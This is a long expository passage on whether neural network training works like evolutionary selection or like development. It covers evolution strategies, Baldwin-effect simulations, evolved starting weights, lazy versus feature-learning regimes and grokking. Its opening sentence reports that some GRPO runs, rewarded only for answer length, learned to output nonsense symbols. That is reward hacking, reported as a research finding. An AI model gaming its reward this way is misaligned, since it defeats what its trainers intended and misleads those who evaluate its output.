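When the reward depended only on how short the answers were, some GRPO runs learned to output nonsense symbols, but the evolution strategies did not. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is because evolution strategies favour networks that still score well when their weights are changed slightly, which rules out tricks that work only at one exact setting of the weights.

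Each score rates a whole copy of the network, so it can also depend on how several of that copy's outputs relate to each other. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies for this reason, to train a model's answers together with its reports of whether it knows them.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method much faster by building each mutation from small pieces that a graphics processor can handle efficiently. They used up to 1,048,576 copies to train a small language model from scratch. Its error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network trained with gradients on the same amount of data per step, but its training took about 180 times as much computing time. The two networks had different architectures, so the training method alone may not explain the difference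 in error. The researchers also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights, which improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 competition.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, as the number of weights d grows, the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the gradient, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A mutation's total length is about σ√d, so the whole mutation must become small, not just the change to each weight.

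### Similar scores from different weights

The fine-tuning experiments suggest how far actual training can be from this limit. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights by an evolution strategy and, separately, by GRPO. After 100 rounds with 30 copies each, the model trained by the evolution strategy solved 75.1% of Countdown problems, and the one trained by GRPO solved 74.5%. But the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far. With σ at 0.0015, each mutation had a length of about 95, while GRPO moved the weights a distance of 1 over its whole training.

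Most of the extra distance came from a random walk. Gradient descent doesn't change the weights in directions that don't affect the score, but random changes accumulate there. For a completely flat loss, Hoy and colleagues derive an expected squared distance of α²Td/N after T rounds. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this gives 7,500, or a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. After four tasks and 400 rounds, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.0.

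In biological terms, nearly all of this change is drift. The useless changes were carried along with useful ones in the same copies, like genes that spread because they sit beside a favoured gene. They may also do harm. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, suggest that such large and widespread changes caused their models to lose earlier abilities. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% after four tasks with the evolution strategy, but rose to 78.3% with GRPO.

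It is less clear whether the methods produce different mechanisms. Hoy and colleagues mixed the two final sets of weights in various proportions, and the mixtures worked about as well as the originals. This suggests that the solutions are compatible and perhaps closely related. However, the cosine between the two methods' changes to the weights (1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle) was only about 0.0001. If the evolution strategy had made GRPO's change plus unrelated noise, the cosine would have been about 1/87, roughly a hundred times larger. The evolution strategy must therefore have reached the same accuracy mostly through other changes, though these could still have strengthened the same circuits.

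Comparing circuits directly would settle this, but Hoy and colleagues compared only weights and scores. Fine-tuning is also a weak test of how mechanisms arise, because gradient descent had already built most of the model's circuits before either method was applied. Training small networks from scratch, one with each method, would be more informative.

### Equal paths and equal explanations

The table compares the methods. The unit is one set of weights for mutation and evolution strategies, and one continuing network for gradient descent.

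| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants kept or dropped | Yes, two at a time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Blended by score, then deleted | No | Yes, through the new centre |
| Identical copies under gradient descent | Copies but no variants | Nothing kept or discarded | Yes | Each step starts from the last |

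Sober's classroom showed that one outcome can have two explanations. Two processes can also have different explanations when they agree at every step, so the equivalence results do not show that the explanations are the same. Suppose a headteacher replaces a few weak readers in one classroom every week, while a teacher gives lessons in another, and the average reading level rises equally in both. The weekly averages would match all year, even though the first class could improve without any child learning anything and the second without any child leaving.

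Matching paths are still useful for prediction. Two methods that produce the same weights also produce the same circuits, so a researcher can study whichever method is easier. Part of the explanation can also be the same, since under either method a particular weight may have risen because raising it lowered the loss. But that doesn't establish whether a network with a lower weight ever existed and was eliminated. To show that the string-closing circuit was selected over a rival, a researcher would have to find the rival in the training record, because a proof about average paths can't show that one existed.

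## Selection of starting weights followed by learning

A program can also alternate selection with learning. It breeds a population of networks over many generations, and each network learns during its lifetime but passes on only its starting weights. The program stores these weights separately from the learned ones, so we can tell which results came from selection and which from learning.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a very simple case to test the Baldwin effect, the 1890s idea that learning can steer evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned.

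### Twenty connections

Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene marked 1 includes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. A network is useful only if it has all 20 connections. One with 19 is no more useful than one with none, so failure doesn't show how close a network came, as with the lock that opens only when every letter is right. With only 1s and 0s, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible networks.

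Learning consists of guessing. An organism sets all its switches at random up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits on the useful network. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the fitness of an organism that succeeds on guess g as

1 + 19 × (1000 − g)/1000

An organism that succeeds on guess 500 has a fitness of 10.5. One born with all 20 connections has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. The 1,000 organisms then breed in proportion to their fitness, without mutation, and each child takes some genes from each of two parents. A child can inherit a switch from a parent, but not the setting the parent found for it by guessing.

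At the start, half the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. A single 0 makes success impossible, and only about 3 organisms in 1,000 have no 0s (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). Belew estimates that two organisms succeed in each early generation, assuming that those without a 0 have ten ? genes each. But they have 13 on average, which lowers the estimate to about one success every two generations.

A successful organism can leave up to 20 times as many children as a failed one. Most of these children inherit a 0 from the other parent, but 1s and ?s slowly become more common. Once two successful organisms mate, their children have no 0s, and the change speeds up. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports that the 0s are gone by about the twentieth generation, leaving 55% 1s and 45% ?s. According to *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness in the original simulation reached about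 11.6 after 50 generations; it would have been about 1 without learning. Those generations contained 50,000 organisms, less than 5% of the number of possible networks. When Hinton and Nowlan ran the simulation without learning, evolution never solved the problem.

Learning let organisms gain fitness without having a 1 in every gene. An organism with fourteen 1s and six switches needs 64 guesses on average, which gives it a fitness of about 18.8. If the same six genes were 0s, its fitness would be 1. Houghton obtained a similar effect without learning by putting organisms into groups of four and counting a group as successful if, for each connection, at least one member had a 1. The average number of 1s rose quickly to about 16 out of 20.

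Learning also weakens selection on the last few switches. An organism with five switches left to learn instead of six needs 32 guesses on average, which makes it only 3% fitter. In Belew's version, about 30% of genes were still ?s after 500 generations.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulation therefore showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. They say that demonstrating the Baldwin effect requires the learned trait to become innate, with no ?s left. They ran the simulation until every organism had the same genes. In 16.7% of runs, all the genes were 1s, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate the chance of this without learning at about 1 in 10 million. Learning thus made the innate network far more likely, although most runs still did not produce it.

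Late in such a run, an organism might have fourteen 1s and six correctly set switches. It has the fourteen connections because it inherited them, and the other six because it guessed them correctly. Selection explains why the population has no 0s, but learning is part of that explanation, since organisms without 0s left more children only because they could learn the remaining connections.

The guessing is less like Sam's reading lessons than it looks, because each organism tries random settings of its switches and no guess builds on the one before.

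### Evolved starting weights

In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork replaced the guessing with a learning rule that corrects weights after mistakes. They bred 200 networks to recognise images of the letters A to E. A string of 490 bits set each network's starting weights. The program scored each network after training but passed on its original bits.

A moderate amount of training produced the best starting weights after 100 generations. After 500 training presentations every network recognised all five letters, so networks with good starting weights had no advantage in selection. Giving each network a random number of presentations, from 0 to 40, worked better than giving every network 20. Some networks then received very little training, which exposed poor starting weights.

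Within one generation, training typically raised scores by only about 5%. Keesing and Stork conclude that a network's performance depended more on its ancestors' learning than on its own. The ancestors' learning could have this effect only by changing which networks bred.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, also treat evolution as a way of finding a network's starting weights. In each generation, their program copies the best networks with a little random noise, trains each copy by gradient descent, and then scores it. It makes the next generation from the winners' weights as they were before training.

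In one task, networks learned which attributes go with which items, for example that a canary can sing. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the loss was no lower than at the start, and at times it had risen. But when Midler and Vazquez then trained the evolved network by ordinary gradient descent, it reached their standard in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for an unevolved network. Unevolved networks separated plants from animals before they separated birds from fish, while the evolved network separated items at every level at once.

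The second task was to balance a pole on a moving platform. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone both produced networks that kept the pole balanced for the full 1,000 time steps. The combined method produced a network that kept it balanced for about 5 steps, no better than an untrained network. Even so, its choices of left or right agreed with those of the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

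The journal eLife published this work with an assessment that called the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked how much selection contributed, and proposed a comparison in which a single network repeatedly gets a little training and a little noise. But that comparison would pass on trained weights, which the original method never does. A closer comparison would keep the method the same but choose the parents at random.

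The result of that experiment isn't obvious. The program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every generation. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would give the weights a typical size of about 0.6, while the starting weights were no larger than 0.1. Larger weights alone can speed up learning. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so learning is slow when both are small. If networks with randomly chosen parents learned just as fast, drift rather than selection would explain the head start.

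In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer studies the same arrangement through theory instead of experiments. In the model, genes set both a network's starting weights and its learning rule. Changes during a life are "ontogenic" (part of the individual's development), and changes between generations are "phylogenic" (part of the lineage).

Grimmer's example is a species of bird whose young must learn to recognise predators, which differ from one generation to the next. Every mistake carries the same small risk of death. If the risk is 1%, a bird that makes 20 mistakes while learning has an 82% chance of surviving them, and a bird that makes 60 has a 55% chance, even if both end up equally skilled. Selection therefore favours birds that learn quickly. Grimmer shows that the logarithm of fitness in this model is the sum of the logarithms of the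 chances of surviving each encounter. That sum has the same form as the quantity maximised by MAML++, a method for finding starting weights from which a network learns well.

A network with one weight illustrates what selection and learning each explain. Suppose the correct weight is 2 in half the generations and 4 in the others, and each lesson moves the weight halfway to the correct value. In a generation where the correct weight is 4, a network that starts at 0 moves to 2, 3 and then 3.5 over three lessons, while one that starts at 3 reaches 3.5 in one. If networks with larger total errors have fewer offspring, selection will bring the starting weights to about 3. It can't bring them to 4, since 4 is wrong in half the generations. Selection then explains why starting weights in the population are near 3, and learning explains why this network finished near 4 rather than near 2.

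Grimmer also proves that the average genes of a lineage move up the gradient of log-fitness, with some random noise, so a program could also use gradients to compute the evolutionary stage. *Direct From Darwin* extends the result, treating gradient descent with the right noise as a faithful simulation of evolution in asexual organisms. The variance of the noise must equal the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any growth in the variance of the tracked population. If mutation adds 0.01 and the population's variance stays at 0.04, the noise must have a variance of 0.01. The same paper criticises Whitelam and colleagues for taking their acceptance rule from physics, which makes their result of little use to biologists.

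However, the 0.04 represents differences among organisms that the program never creates, so here too a matching path does not mean that any network outcompeted another.

### Two readings of ordinary training

Most language models have no such evolutionary stage, because engineers set their starting weights at random. Two proposals still divide these models' history into evolution and individual change, but they disagree on which one includes gradient descent.

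Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to the evolution of a species, and in-context learning to human learning. A model learns in context when it picks up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Buckman points out that training is slow, needs far more text than any person reads, and can wipe out old skills when it adds new ones. In-context learning, like human learning, can work from a handful of examples.

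Human ancestry and language model training can involve comparable amounts of language. Grimmer estimates that a line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). But what a parent hears changes a species' genes only by influencing who has children, whereas gradient descent uses the error on each token to correct the weights directly.

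Buckman raises a different objection, that large models have more parameters than human DNA could store, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. He also supports the analogy with the result that evolution follows the gradient under certain assumptions. As the comparison with mutation showed, that result describes the path of change and doesn't give gradient descent a population to select from. The analogy helps separate what a model brings to a conversation from what it picks up there, but it gives no reason to think that training selected among rival networks.

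In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) treat the papers and code that researchers publish each year as a population. These differ from one another, borrow traits from earlier work, and do not all last. For example, ReLU, a simple formula for a neuron's output, became common as an older one, tanh, declined. Kaznatcheev and Kording define development as everything that turns a written description of an algorithm into a trained model. They compare gradient descent, which is part of development, to the way blood vessels grow in response to cells that need oxygen.

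They also argue that flexible development makes evolution easier. In 2002 Kording had to write separate code for a network's loss and its gradient, and a mismatch between them could ruin the model. By 2022 Kaznatcheev only had to write the loss, because software computed the gradient. A researcher can now try a new loss without getting two changes right at once. The software has much the same effect as the switches in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, which let organisms succeed with only some of their connections fixed in advance.

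This reading fits the tests for selection better than Buckman's does, because designs with ReLU and tanh existed side by side, but it is still a sketch. Kaznatcheev and Kording say that they have not measured how strongly traits pass from one year's papers to the next, and that the evolving units might be scientists rather than papers. A design could also spread because a famous laboratory used it.

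This account adds a plan with its own history, which the comparison with a chick lacked. Competition among designs may help explain why a network has attention heads, but not why a particular network used one to close strings.

### A hundred seeds and a test

Laboratories also choose among finished networks. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 networks that differ only in their seeds, and 30 of them acquire the string-closing circuit. Only those 30 pass a test. The laboratory then picks one of them at random, run 42, and releases it.

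The test explains why the released model is one with the circuit. Without the test, the chance of releasing such a model would have been only 30%. But gradient descent, working on run 42's starting weights and data, explains why run 42 acquired the circuit. As with the engineer's twenty networks, reversing the test would have changed which model the laboratory released, but not whether run 42 had the circuit. If the loss in run 42 alone had ignored closing quote marks, the laboratory would have released one of the other 29.

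A real test would probably check the networks' outputs, not their circuits. If 10 of the other 70 networks closed strings in some other way, 40 would pass, and the chance that the released model had this circuit would be 75%.

The table compares this case with the others. In the first three rows, the unit is a complete set of genes, switch settings or starting weights. In the fourth it is a published design, and in the last it is a trained network.

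| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switch settings in one organism | One after another | Yes | No | No |
| Evolved starting weights | Yes | Yes, if selection beats drift | No | Yes |
| Published designs | Yes | Plausibly, but unmeasured | No | Yes |
| 100 seeds and a test | Yes | Yes | Not by the test | No |

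Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, is less clear-cut. Suppose run 42 has the circuit at step 40,000 but loses it by step 60,000, and the laboratory releases the earlier copy. If each copy is a separate network, this is the same kind of choice as before. But if the copies are one network at different times, the choice helps explain why that network has the circuit on release, much as ending a course early might explain why a student hasn't picked up a bad habit.

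A test can also affect networks that don't exist yet. Suppose that, of the 100 runs, 24 of the 60 with one learning rate acquired the circuit, but only 6 of the 40 with another rate did. If the laboratory notices that most of the admitted networks used the first rate and uses that rate for all of its next 100 runs, about 40 of those runs should acquire the circuit, instead of 30. The sorting has become cumulative, although gradient descent still has to build the circuit separately in each run.

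## Fixed features reweighted or new features built in wide networks

Gradient descent has less to build in run 42 if the starting weights already supply useful features. A feature is a property of the input that some unit or direction in the network responds to. A network with thousands of neurons in each layer starts with many random features, some of which may be useful. In lazy training, the weights barely move, and training changes only how much each starting feature contributes to the output. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the features themselves change.

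An engineer can move a network between lazy training and feature learning by changing one setting, the scale of its starting weights or of its output. In the mathematics of small networks, selection sometimes occurs in feature learning but not in lazy training. The setting therefore doesn't turn selection into development, even though lazy training seems to select from features the seed supplied, while feature learning seems to make new ones.

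### Large and small starting weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analysed a two-layer network simple enough to work through by hand in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. The network multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. Each coefficient is the difference between two squared weights, p² − q². The weights are squared because a signal passes through one weight into a hidden neuron and an equal weight out of it. All the weights start at the same value, α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

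Suppose the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a correct output of 2. Many pairs of coefficients fit it, including 1 and 0, 0 and 2, and 0.8 and 0.4. The pair that gradient descent reaches depends on α. The table gives the results for very small steps.

| | α = 10 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Final coefficient of the first input | 0.8 | 0.9995 |
| Final coefficient of the second input | 0.4 | 0.001 |
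| Largest change in a weight | From 10 to 10.02 | From 0.001 to about 1 |

With large starting weights, training is lazy. No weight changes by more than about 0.2%, and the network ends up using both inputs. With small starting weights, a weight grows a thousandfold and the network relies almost entirely on the first input. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, among all the coefficients that fit the data, training finds those with the smallest sum of squares when the starting weights are very large, and those with the smallest sum of absolute values when they are very small. Minimising absolute values favours solutions that use few inputs, which helps when only r of d inputs matter. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as r log d with small starting weights, but as d with large ones.

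### The straight-line approximation

Lazy training is easier to analyse than other training because any smooth function looks almost straight over a short enough distance. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here f(x; w) is the network's output on input x. ∇f(x; w₀) is the gradient of this output, not of the loss, and has one entry for each weight. The dot means multiplying each entry by the change in its weight, then adding up the products.

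The entries of ∇f(x; w₀) depend on the input and the seed but not on training, so they act as a fixed set of features, with the changes in the weights as their coefficients. The output therefore changes linearly with the weights, though it can still depend on x in a complicated way.

The straight-line approximation is more accurate when the scale α is larger. For example, suppose the network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ starts with both weights at 1. Its starting output is subtracted so that training begins from zero, and the result is multiplied by α. On an input of 1, the network then outputs α(w₁w₂ − 1), and the correct output is 1. According to the approximation, each weight should rise by 1/(2α), but the real network would then output 1 + 1/(4α). The error is 25% when α is 1 and the weights rise to 1.5, but only 0.25% when α is 100 and they rise to 1.005.

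Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved that nearly any smooth model stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor α. Over a given training time, the distance the weights move and the gap between the model's output and the approximation both shrink in proportion to 1/α. Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training and attributed it to scale, whereas earlier work had linked it to very wide networks. Multiplying the starting weights of a typical two-layer network by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its output by 100.

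### The neural tangent kernel

The approximation also shows how correcting one answer affects others. Suppose the output on a training input x′ is too high by e, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x′; w₀). By the formula above, the output on any other input x then changes by −ηe K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name. If a network with two weights has gradients (3, 1) on one input and (2, −1) on another, K is their dot product, 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so a gradient step that lowers one output also lowers the other. If the second gradient is (1, −3), K is zero, and correcting one output doesn't change the other.

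Jacot and colleagues proved that, if the starting weights are scaled in a particular way, the kernel of an infinitely wide network is the same for every seed and stays constant throughout training. The kernel is then enough to predict exactly how training on squared error will proceed. The error splits into components that shrink exponentially, each at its own constant rate.

A wide network can learn even if each of its features changes very little, because many small changes can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden neurons and each output weight is about 0.01. If every neuron's response shifts by only 0.01 and all the shifts push the output the same way, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Whether "the unit" changed in lazy training therefore depends on whether the unit is a neuron or the whole network.

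A wide network can still learn new features if its output weights start small enough. If they start at about 0.0001 instead of 0.01, each neuron's response has to shift by about 1 to change the output by the same amount. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) studied a broad family of ways to shrink the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. They proved that whenever training is stable and the output changes at all, the infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The Standard setup leads to a fixed kernel in this limit, so they proposed a modified setup that lets every layer learn features.

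This division is sharp only at infinite width, and a network of ordinary size can fall in between. The definitions of the two regimes also allow them to overlap. Yang and Hu point out that a two-layer linear network, trained only in its first layer, would belong to both.

### Accuracy in each regime

Chizat and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons. The neurons turned until they lined up with the teacher's three when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large. The network fitted its training examples almost perfectly in both cases. In a version with 100 inputs, error on new examples increased with the size of the starting weights.

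They also trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used an output scale of ten million for lazy training. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| Network | Standard training | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| Widened VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| Widened ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

After lazy training, the neurons responded to the same images as before training. Two older methods that don't learn features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%, so the lazy networks did badly even for systems with fixed features. This is partly because they had not finished learning, and classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4%. The table therefore overstates the benefit of being able to change features.

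Woodworth and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was cleaner because all their networks classified every training image correctly. Networks with starting weights up to twice the usual size misclassified about 1.4% of new digits, and those with starting weights at least 50 times the usual size misclassified about 2.4%. When they trained only the output layer and left the hidden neurons' weights at their starting values, the error was 2.7%.

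Yang and Hu tested their theory on Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the lazy limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random. In feature-learning networks, cities and states formed separate groups, and the separation was clearer in wider networks. The feature-learning limit also did better on analogies, such as finding the word that is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman".

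### A run that passes from lazy to rich

A single training run can go through both regimes. In grokking, a network's error falls early on its training examples but much later on new ones. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues attribute the delay to a lazy phase that comes before feature learning.

In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer network to compute the square of a particular weighted sum of its inputs. The network's starting features suited linear functions much better than squares. It therefore began by fitting the training examples with a largely linear function, which made its predictions on new examples worse. After one or two thousand passes through the data, its weights began to align with those in the weighted sum, and the error on new examples fell.

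The delay occurs only with an intermediate amount of data. With D inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn such a square, while a network that learns features needs only about D. For 100 inputs, that is very roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. Between these amounts, a network can fit its training examples lazily without predicting new ones correctly, and still have enough data to learn the right feature later.

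Raising the output scale lengthened the delay, and lowering it far enough removed it. The output scale also controlled grokking on MNIST and in a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned modular addition. Kumar and colleagues did not examine the transformer's circuits. In the squares task, networks with less suitable starting features took longer but could end up with a lower error, because reweighting those features left so much error that the features had to change.

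Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without it, in networks whose weights grew overall. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes mathematically how a fast lazy phase is followed by a slow rich one, and says weight decay can trigger or speed up the shift from one to the other. How the size of the weights affects the delay before a network generalizes is still unclear, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025).

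Early in a run of this kind, the network's answers come from features set by the random seed. Later they come from features that training has changed, so the two stages need different explanations.

### Reweighting without elimination

Training in the lazy phase eliminates nothing, although this phase looks like the better candidate for selection because its features exist side by side from the start and training doesn't alter them. In the example with α = 10, the network ends with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4, the same 2 to 1 ratio as the inputs. The ratio is the same at every step of training, so neither input displaces the other.

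Lazy training is a form of regression, the standard statistical method for fitting coefficients to data. Solving a set of equations would give the same coefficients without any gradual process, and few people would call that selection. Pruning, in which an engineer deletes parts of a random network and keeps the rest, is a much better example of selection among features that the random seed supplied.

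In lazy training, a feature with a coefficient of zero is at no disadvantage. Its coefficient grows as soon as the data give it an error to correct, at a speed that doesn't depend on its current size, whereas a gene variant with a frequency of zero returns only through mutation or migration. A coefficient near zero is therefore not equivalent to elimination, as a defender of the selectional reading might argue it is for useless features.

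### The curve of a spreading gene

Feature learning from small weights resembles the spread of a gene much more closely. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied two-layer linear networks. They split the task into modes, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern. A mode's strength, s, measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated in the training data.

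For a single mode, the network multiplies the input pattern by w₁ and then by w₂, and the product a = w₁w₂ should reach s. With a loss of ½(s − a)² and very small steps, gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − a) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − a). The rate of change of the product is therefore (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so w₁² + w₂² = 2a and

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

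One unit of time is 1/η training steps. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Population geneticists use the equation dp/dt = cp(1 − p) for the frequency p of a gene variant with a constant advantage c over the only other variant. If we write p for a/s, the fraction of the mode learned so far, Saxe's equation becomes this one, with c = 2s.

In lazy training, the corresponding equation for one fixed feature is da/dt = s − a, in units that make its rate 1. The table shows how long a takes to get from 0.001 to half of s under each equation.

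| Strength | da/dt = 2a(s − a) | da/dt = s − a |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| s = 2 | 1.90 | 0.69 |

The times in the middle column come from the formula (1/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀), where a₀ is the starting value. When the stronger mode is half-learned in feature learning, the weaker one has reached only about 0.04, whereas in lazy training both are half-learned at the same time. Reducing the starting value from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the weaker mode's time in feature learning to about 6.9 but leaves the lazy time at 0.69. If a starts at exactly zero in feature learning, it stays there, just as selection cannot spread a gene variant that no member of the population carries.

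The formula also closely matched networks that started from small random weights, and one nonlinear network trained on the same task. It may explain why the unevolved networks in Midler and Vazquez's experiment separated plants from animals before birds from fish, because broad distinctions tend to be the strongest modes in such data.

Saxe and colleagues note that this pattern captures aspects of how infants learn broad categories before narrow ones, and *Neural networks* (2023), a review, adds that researchers have long used deep networks to model this development. An equation that describes the spread of a gene therefore also helps describe how children learn categories.

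### When features compete

Saxe's modes grow like genes, but in this simple case, as Saxe and colleagues write, "they do not compete, or even interact with each other." If we remove the mode of strength 2 from the data, the mode of strength 1 still takes 3.45 units of time to get halfway. A gene stops spreading when 1 − p, the frequency of the rival variant, reaches zero, whereas a mode stops growing when s − a, the error remaining in that mode, reaches zero.

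Features compete only if the growth of one changes the error that drives the growth of the other. This happens in Woodworth's network, where both inputs contribute to the same output. In the example with α = 0.001, all the squared weights start at one millionth. Because the first input is twice as large as the second, its positive squared weight, p², always grows at twice the percentage rate. When the first input's p² has grown a millionfold, to about 1, the second's has grown only a thousandfold, to about 0.001. Almost no error remains at that point, so the second's stops growing. If the first input were missing from the data, the second's coefficient would reach 2.

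If we track shares instead of sizes, the comparison with genes becomes exact. Let p now stand for the first input's share of the two positive squared weights, and g₁ and g₂ for their percentage growth rates. Then

dp/dt = (g₁ − g₂)p(1 − p)

This is the gene equation with g₁ − g₂ as the advantage, and here 1 − p really is the rival's share. The first input's share rises from 50% to 99.9%. Lazy training also has a shared error, but for a given error each coefficient grows by a fixed amount regardless of its current size, so the shares never change. This kind of competition requires both a shared error and growth in proportion to size.

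The process still differs from selection in a population, because the losing variant grows to a thousand times its initial size. The advantage g₁ − g₂ is proportional to the remaining error, so it disappears when training succeeds, even if the losing variant still has a share. Whether one variant replaced another depends on what we count, as with Sober's two lizards on a rock.

Losers do shrink if the network is too small. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with fewer hidden neurons than the task has modes ends up with only the strongest ones. Suppose two modes have strengths of 2 and 1, but there is only one hidden neuron. If the neuron's input and output weights for each mode are equal, the equations become

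da₁/dt = 2a₁(2 − a₁ − a₂) and da₂/dt = 2a₂(1 − a₁ − a₂)

Both modes start at 0.001 and grow at first. The weaker one peaks at about 0.022 after 1.90 units of time, when the two add up to 1, then declines to below 0.0001 by time 5. With a second hidden neuron, it could have reached 1. Ecologists use equations like these for two species that live on the same food, where the better competitor drives the other to extinction. These modes meet Garson's condition that each must affect the other's chances of lasting, as do the weights in Gao and colleagues' network, where places are limited.

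The starting weights also matter less in this regime than in lazy training. This is what one would expect of selection, since a fitter gene variant wins from almost any starting frequency, given enough generations. Suppose the weights for the second input start ten times as large as those for the first. In lazy training, with starting weights of 10 and 100, the final coefficients are about 0.04 and 1.92, so the network now relies mainly on the second input. In feature learning, with starting weights of 0.001 and 0.01, they are about 0.95 and 0.10. If all the starting weights are another thousand times smaller, the second coefficient ends at about 0.0001. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the effect of the starting weights' relative sizes vanishes as α approaches zero.

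### Whether the features were there to select

Selection of this kind needs variants that exist at the start. Saxe's modes do have a starting value, but it may mean very little, because a neuron with random weights responds slightly to almost any weighted sum of its inputs. With 100 inputs and a weight vector of length 1, its typical overlap with any given direction is about 0.1. If an overlap this small counts as a variant, the network starts with every possible linear feature.

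In the teacher experiment, it is more natural to say that the neurons turned. They started out pointing in random directions and ended up aligned with the teacher's three. We could also say that their weights grew along those directions and shrank along the others. That description is accurate, but it does not show that a working detector existed at the start.

Selection and development are easier to tell apart in a nonlinear network. Selection among features helps explain the finished network if an individual neuron already responded usefully to the relevant input at the start of training, then gained influence as similar neurons lost it. If useful neurons appear only after their weights have changed substantially, development explains their origin, even if they compete later.

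The table takes an input feature or a mode as the unit in the first four rows, and one neuron in the last.

| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy training | Yes | Reweighted, none eliminated | No | No |
| Separate modes | Yes, but not rivals | Nothing kept over a rival | Only in strength | Growth builds on earlier growth |
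| Inputs with a shared error and small weights | Yes | Yes, counted by share | Only in strength | Growth builds on earlier growth |
| Two modes and one hidden neuron | Yes | Yes | Only in strength | Growth builds on earlier growth |
| A neuron that turns | No rivals needed | Nothing kept or discarded | Yes | Each step starts from the last |

### The regime of large models

Large language models probably learn features during pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Yang and Hu's results imply that pretraining an infinitely wide lazy network would prepare it no better than random initialization for a new task that needs a new output layer. Pretrained language models adapt well to new tasks, so their training can't be close to that limit in every respect. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also finds that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit.

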